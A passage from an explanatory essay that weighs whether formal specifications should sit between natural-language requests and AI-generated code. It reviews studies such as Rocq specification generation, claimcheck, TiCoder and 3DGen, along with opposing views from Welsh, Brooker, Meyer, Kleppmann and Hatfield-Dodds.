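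### First attempts in Rocq

The AutoCLRS specifications went through weeks of criticism and repair. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what models produce without that criticism and repair. The researchers asked six models to specify the 164 HumanEval problems in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. The models saw the reference Python code as well as the description, so this was partly a test of translating code.

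A specification first had to compile. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that the specification accepted the right output on every test, about 756 per problem. Finally, the specification failed if Gemini could prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs for that problem. Rocq checks every proof, so a mistaken proof cannot count. The researchers also wrote their own specifications for all 164 problems and tested them the same way.

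| Author of the specification | Compiles | First test proved | Passes every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 61% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 46% | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 12% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 15% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| Human experts | – | 76% | 30% |

The last row is a baseline for the others. Specifications that experts had written and cross-checked passed only 30% of the time, so most of the failures in that row probably come from the prover. Gemini's 28% is close to that rate, so it doesn't show that the model gets 72% of specifications wrong. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

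Many failures were mistakes in writing Rocq and had little to do with understanding the request. For the three best models, 45% of the specifications that did not compile had type errors, often from confusing Rocq's natural numbers with its integers, and another 22% lacked an import.

Testing against wrong outputs eliminated no specifications. For every model, as many survived this last stage as had passed all the right outputs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications which pass so many tests are usually precise. But right outputs can't expose a weak specification, and the last stage is lenient. A specification survives if Gemini judges that it rejects a wrong output, or tries and fails to prove that it accepts one. So the specifications may be precise, or Gemini may have missed weak ones.

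The study has some direct evidence that a failed proof can wrongly suggest two specifications differ. For 29 problems, both an expert's specification and a model's passed every stage, and Gemini tried to prove each pair equivalent. In three cases, it could prove that one specification implied the other but not the reverse. The researchers read all three pairs and found the two specifications in each equivalent.

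### Translating the specification back into English

All of these methods depend on good tests. The *claimcheck* tool of Amster and colleagues instead compares the specification with the original request, using two language models. The first receives only the specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees. The second receives that description and the request, and checks whether the two match.

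The first model does not see the request because the request could bias its description of the specification. Given a request for a sorted list, it might report that the specification guarantees one even when it does not. In the example of removing an array's first element, it describes the result as containing "all elements except the last one", so the second model only has to detect that "first" and "last" differ.

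Of the 362 items in the Dafny part of the benchmark, 182 are defective but pass Dafny's verifier, and 180 are faithful. The researchers reworded 118 of the faithful items without changing their meaning, so that a model can't score well just by spotting edits. The measure is *macro recall*, the average of the share of faithful items accepted and the share of defective items flagged. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging, *claimcheck* scored 93.1. Sonnet scored 84.0 when given just the request and the specification together, and 88.9 when also given *claimcheck*'s list of harmless rewordings and typical errors, so about half of the gain came from better instructions.

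Hiding the request from the first model accounts for some of the rest. The score fell to 90.1 when that model could see the request, and Amster and colleagues found that, across the benchmark's four languages, the loss came from missed defects. The score also fell, to 91.7, when the judge saw the specification as well as the description.

How much the translation helps depends on the judge. The researchers compared judges using the version in which the judge also sees the specification:

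| Judge (Dafny items) | Direct judgement | Direct, with the list | *claimcheck*, judge also sees the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

With Gemini as the judge, a single call with the list did as well as the two-step method. The blind version might do a little better, but the researchers did not test it with Gemini. As models improve, the extra step may stop being worthwhile for contracts like these, which come from short textbook programs. It is unknown whether the step would help with specifications as long as those in AutoCLRS.

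*claimcheck* also inherits any ambiguity in the request. If the request is "remove duplicates", a specification of either reading could pass as faithful. The English description would at least show which reading the specification requires, so a user who can't read Dafny could object if it was the wrong one.

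## Is a specification needed between the request and the code?

Writing, testing and reading specifications takes effort, and models still get many of them wrong. Lahiri argues in the 2026 article that the effort is worth making, because better code generation alone will not make AI-written software reliable. The argument comes down to four premises:

- Requests in ordinary language leave some behaviour open.
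- A model silently picks one reading of the request.
- People increasingly accept the code without reading it.
- A person can judge a small specification more easily than a program.

Lahiri illustrates the silent choice with the duplicates task. A typical model answers with `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number. A user who wanted [1,3,4] gets code that looks right, runs without errors and returns [1,2,3,4]. That user may never look at the code, since many people now "vibe code", Andrej Karpathy's term for describing a program in words and accepting the result largely without reading it.

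The article barely defends the last premise, but the argument depends on it. Someone who won't read the code is unlikely to read a specification that is just as long and hard to follow.

### From a single test to a whole language

Lahiri counts four kinds of specification as intent formalization:

| Kind | Example | How it constrains the code |
|---|---|---|
| Test | `remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4])` returns [1,3,4] | Someone runs the program on that input |
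| Code contract | An assertion that every number returned occurs once in the input | The computer evaluates it on every run |
| Logical contract | A Dafny postcondition that begins with "for all" | A verifier tries to prove it for every allowed input |
| Domain-specific language | A description of the fields in a network packet | A compiler generates the program from it |

A domain-specific language is a small notation for one type of task, and a description in it can be complete enough to replace the program. Tests and code contracts already work in ordinary languages such as Python and Java. Lahiri weighs the effort of writing them against the risk, with a few tests at the ambiguous points for everyday code and full contracts where a failure would do serious harm. Requirements documents in English don't count as formal specifications, even the structured ones that tools such as GitHub's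 Spec Kit give to coding agents, because no tool can mechanically check code against them.

By this definition, a developer who approves one test has already formalized some intent. The claim that code needs a specification is therefore modest for the entries at the top of the table and much more ambitious for those further down.

### Asking the user about tests

Lahiri's main evidence about users concerns tests. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that asks the user questions before it shows any code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) reported a user study of it.

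TiCoder has a model write many candidate programs and many tests, and runs every test on every candidate. If p candidates pass a test and f fail it, the test's score is min(p, f) ÷ max(p, f). An even split scores 1, and a test that every candidate passes scores 0. The user sees the test with the highest score and decides whether its expected output is right. For a function that should accept two lowercase words joined by an underscore, the question might be whether `"aa_bb_cc"` should return true. Answering "no" removes every candidate that accepts it. When the split is even, either answer removes about half of the candidates.

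Fifteen people each worked on three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they had to identify the one correct program among five candidates. Without TiCoder, they succeeded 40% of the time. When TiCoder showed them two tests and asked whether each should pass, they succeeded 84% of the time. In another version, they had to supply the expected output themselves and succeeded 64% of the time, but with so few participants, the difference from 40% was not statistically significant. Participants reported less mental effort with both versions.

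Some of the gain comes from the study's design. The researchers picked tests that would eliminate one or two wrong programs, so participants who answered correctly had only three or four left to judge. They also had two useful tests that the other participants had to come up with themselves. No participant could edit the request or the code. Lahiri's article describes the participants as professional developers, but the original paper lists six from industry and nine from academia.

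People also made mistakes on very small examples. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Everyone who was shown the answer 0 accepted it, though Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might not have caught a wrong answer of 3. When a user makes this kind of mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

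To test TiCoder on more problems, the researchers used the reference implementation instead of a user to answer the questions. After one question, GPT-4-turbo's top answer was right on 78% of HumanEval problems, up from 63%. The abstract gives an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, but the average across all seven models and both benchmarks in the results table is 33.5. The gains were much larger for weak models. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, five questions with corrected outputs added 52 points for the small model CodeGen-6B and 16 for GPT-4-turbo. Many of the programs that the tests removed were probably just buggy, so the gains don't measure how often a model misreads a request.

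One comparison bears on whether a specification has to be checkable. When the researchers put HumanEval's own tests into GPT-4's prompt, it solved 70% of the problems. It solved 76% with one TiCoder question, whose answer the tool enforced by running the candidate programs. Showing the model the tests did not guarantee that its code would pass them. Coding agents now usually run the tests themselves, which should narrow the difference.

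### Parsers for 20 packet formats

Lahiri's example of using a domain-specific language is *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024). In it, GPT-4 agents read internet standards, which describe packet formats in prose and diagrams, and rewrite the formats in a language called 3D. The EverParse compiler then turns the 3D description into C code and guarantees that the code accepts exactly the packets the description allows. The description can be far shorter than the code. For IPv6, 10 lines of 3D produced 341 lines of C.

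Lahiri's article reports that 3DGen produced verified parsers for 20 formats. It gives DNS, TLS extensions and QUIC as examples, but none of these is among the 20 in the original paper. The researchers tested each format description by comparing it with Wireshark, a network analyser, on a set of real and generated packets. For 9 formats, at least one of the agents' five attempts agreed with Wireshark on every packet. For the other 11, two of the researchers reread the standards, concluded that Wireshark was usually too permissive, and corrected the expected results by hand. After that, at least one description passed for every format. The figure of 20 is right, but for more than half the formats people had to decide what the standards meant.

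Seven of the formats already had 3D descriptions written by EverParse's developers. The agents' descriptions were equivalent to the developers' for two formats, and for three others they exposed errors in the developers' versions. For TCP and IPv4, the agents' descriptions passed all the tests but left out constraints. The C code generated from them would still be provably correct, because the proof checks the code against the description, not the standard. When the researchers added tests based on the developers' IPv4 description, the agents produced an equivalent one.

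### Going straight to code

The case for doing without formal specifications comes mostly from people who were writing separately from Lahiri, not debating him directly. Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who had co-founded an AI start-up, made the boldest forecast. In *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh (2023) argued that fifty years of research on programming languages had not made people good at writing or maintaining programs, and that instead of programming, people would teach models to solve problems directly.

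If the model does the task itself, there is no program to verify. In *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* (Communications of the ACM), Welsh gives the example of summarizing an article, which language models do every day although nobody could write an algorithm for it. Nobody could write a full postcondition for a good summary either, which limits Lahiri's proposal. This limit matters less for a packet parser or a payroll system, where people can say which outputs are right. In his 2023 talk, Welsh also kept a human code reviewer in the software team of the future.

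In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’* (December 2025), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defends the use of ordinary language even for conventional programs. He accepts that it is ambiguous but points out that almost all software already starts from requests in ordinary language. Developers fill the gaps with context and by asking questions, such as whether a "daily average" means the mean or the median. A language model can take part in the same conversation. On this view, corrections are how the specification gets made, and critics are wrong to count each one as a failure and to imagine a single step from a vague request to a perfect program.

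This is a good reply to the premise that a model silently picks a reading, since the user can object once the result is visible. But Brooker concedes that it may not be obvious when an answer is wrong and another round is needed. For software where exact answers matter, Brooker would still use formal tools, and approves of a system that translates a written policy into logic for the customer to review, which is close to what Lahiri proposes.

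Another option is to keep an independent check but have a language model do it. Such a checker makes more mistakes than a proof tool, but it can handle requirements that nobody has managed to formalize. That may be a good trade-off for low-stakes software. In the HoarePrompt comparison, GPT-5.5 judged C programs better with descriptions in words than through formal specifications, which gives this approach some support.

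### What models can do without a specification

Direct generation has improved quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. In its original results, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new results show some capabilities still improving exponentially.

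Welsh's forecast looks much less extravagant than it did in 2023. But models have improved most clearly on tasks whose answers a program can check, where somebody has already decided what counts as success. Their results are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, is closer to everyday requests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had more than 20 open-source maintainers write tasks for their own projects and define what they would accept. A solution scores zero if it breaks a requirement that a maintainer would consider non-negotiable. Otherwise it gets a weighted score for correctness, tests, style and staying within the task's scope. On the harder version from October,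 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8% (Cognition, *FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026).

These scores don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, and a model can lose marks even when it understands the request. But Cognition says, from experience with its own agent, that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. It is unclear how much formal specifications would help, because a postcondition can't easily express that a change should be small or follow a project's conventions. Lahiri lists changes to existing code as an open problem, along with software that has side effects or runs concurrently.

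### Is a specification easier to judge than a program?

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel with contracts built in, supports formal methods but doubts that specifying is the easy part. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) argues that writing prompts is a form of requirements engineering, which is one of the hardest parts of software development. He also writes that formal requirements are as hard to develop as programs, and that many specification languages look like programming languages.

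Martin Kleppmann is more optimistic in *Prediction* (2025), where he expects AI to make proofs easy to produce and formal verification common. Proving the 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 operating-system kernel correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. If models can write such proofs, the hard part becomes stating the right properties to prove. Kleppmann considers that much easier than writing the proof by hand. This is compatible with Meyer's view that stating the properties is about as hard as writing the program.

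Neither comparison settles whether *reading* a specification is easier than reading code. The IPv6 example suggests that it can be, at least in a language designed for the purpose, although generated C may be longer than what a person would write. The one-line specification for removing duplicates suggests the opposite, since it was almost the program itself. Experts also make mistakes with short specifications. EverParse's developers made errors in three of their seven descriptions, even though they had designed the language. Large systems also need a lot of specification, such as the roughly 5,000 lines in AutoCLRS. The premise holds best for individual examples, but in one TiCoder task, half of those who had to supply the output themselves got it wrong.

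### Repeated misreadings and running software

If one model writes both the code and the specification, it may misread the request the same way in both. The verifier would then prove that the wrong program meets the wrong specification. Models can also copy a bug from existing code into the specification, and Meyer warns that hallucination is now a risk for specifications too.

TiCoder has a related weakness. If every candidate program keeps one copy of each number, a test that expects [1,2,3,4] scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list, although this user most needs to see it. TiCoder can still show tests when the candidates agree, and the user could then object. Users can object to a Dafny contract in the same way only if they can read it or have a reliable translation, which *claimcheck* tries to provide.

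Running the software may reveal a misunderstanding sooner than any formula, as the exchange with OpenSSH did in the SSH example. But it shows only what the program does on the inputs that happen to arise, and an attacker can look for inputs that ordinary use never produces. The 3DGen paper notes that the Linux kernel's code for reading TCP headers contained an out-of-bounds memory access for nearly 20 years before a patch in 2019.

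### Properties, contracts and who checks them

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used Python library for property-based testing. The programmer states a property that should always hold, and the library searches for an input that violates it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that Hypothesis connects properties directly to the implementation and skips the specification. The talk is not a wholesale rejection of Lahiri's position, because it is mainly about exaggerated claims for formal verification in AI safety, and Hatfield-Dodds says in it that formal verification has a place.

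The two also use the word "specification" differently. For Hatfield-Dodds, a specification describes what the system does, and a property is something that the description might guarantee. For Lahiri, any checkable statement of intent is a specification. A Hypothesis test for the duplicates task could check the occurs-once postcondition from earlier by generating random lists and confirming that every number returned occurs exactly once in the input. Fakhoury and colleagues, including Lahiri, list property-based tests among the richer kinds of formal specification that TiCoder might support. Brooker also recommends such tests to give the conversation more structure.

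So there is little disagreement about tests and properties. The remaining disagreement is about full logical contracts, particularly which software needs them. Brooker thinks the results of most programs don't matter enough to require such precision. Meyer agrees about casual software, such as a demo or a club's website, but he wants formal verification to spread from safety-critical systems to ordinary business software, partly because errors accumulate. If each of 1,000 modules independently has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole system has only a 37% chance.

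Someone also has to check the contracts. Meyer proposes "vibe-contracting", in which people and models develop the specification and the code together, using a verifier at each step to check whether the two agree. Kleppmann would let agents translate between formal and ordinary language, and thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. He may be right, but in AutoCLRS the reviewing agents missed gaps that a human expert or a small test later found. Lahiri wants to ask the user only about the points most likely to matter, but acknowledges that TiCoder's way of finding those points takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.
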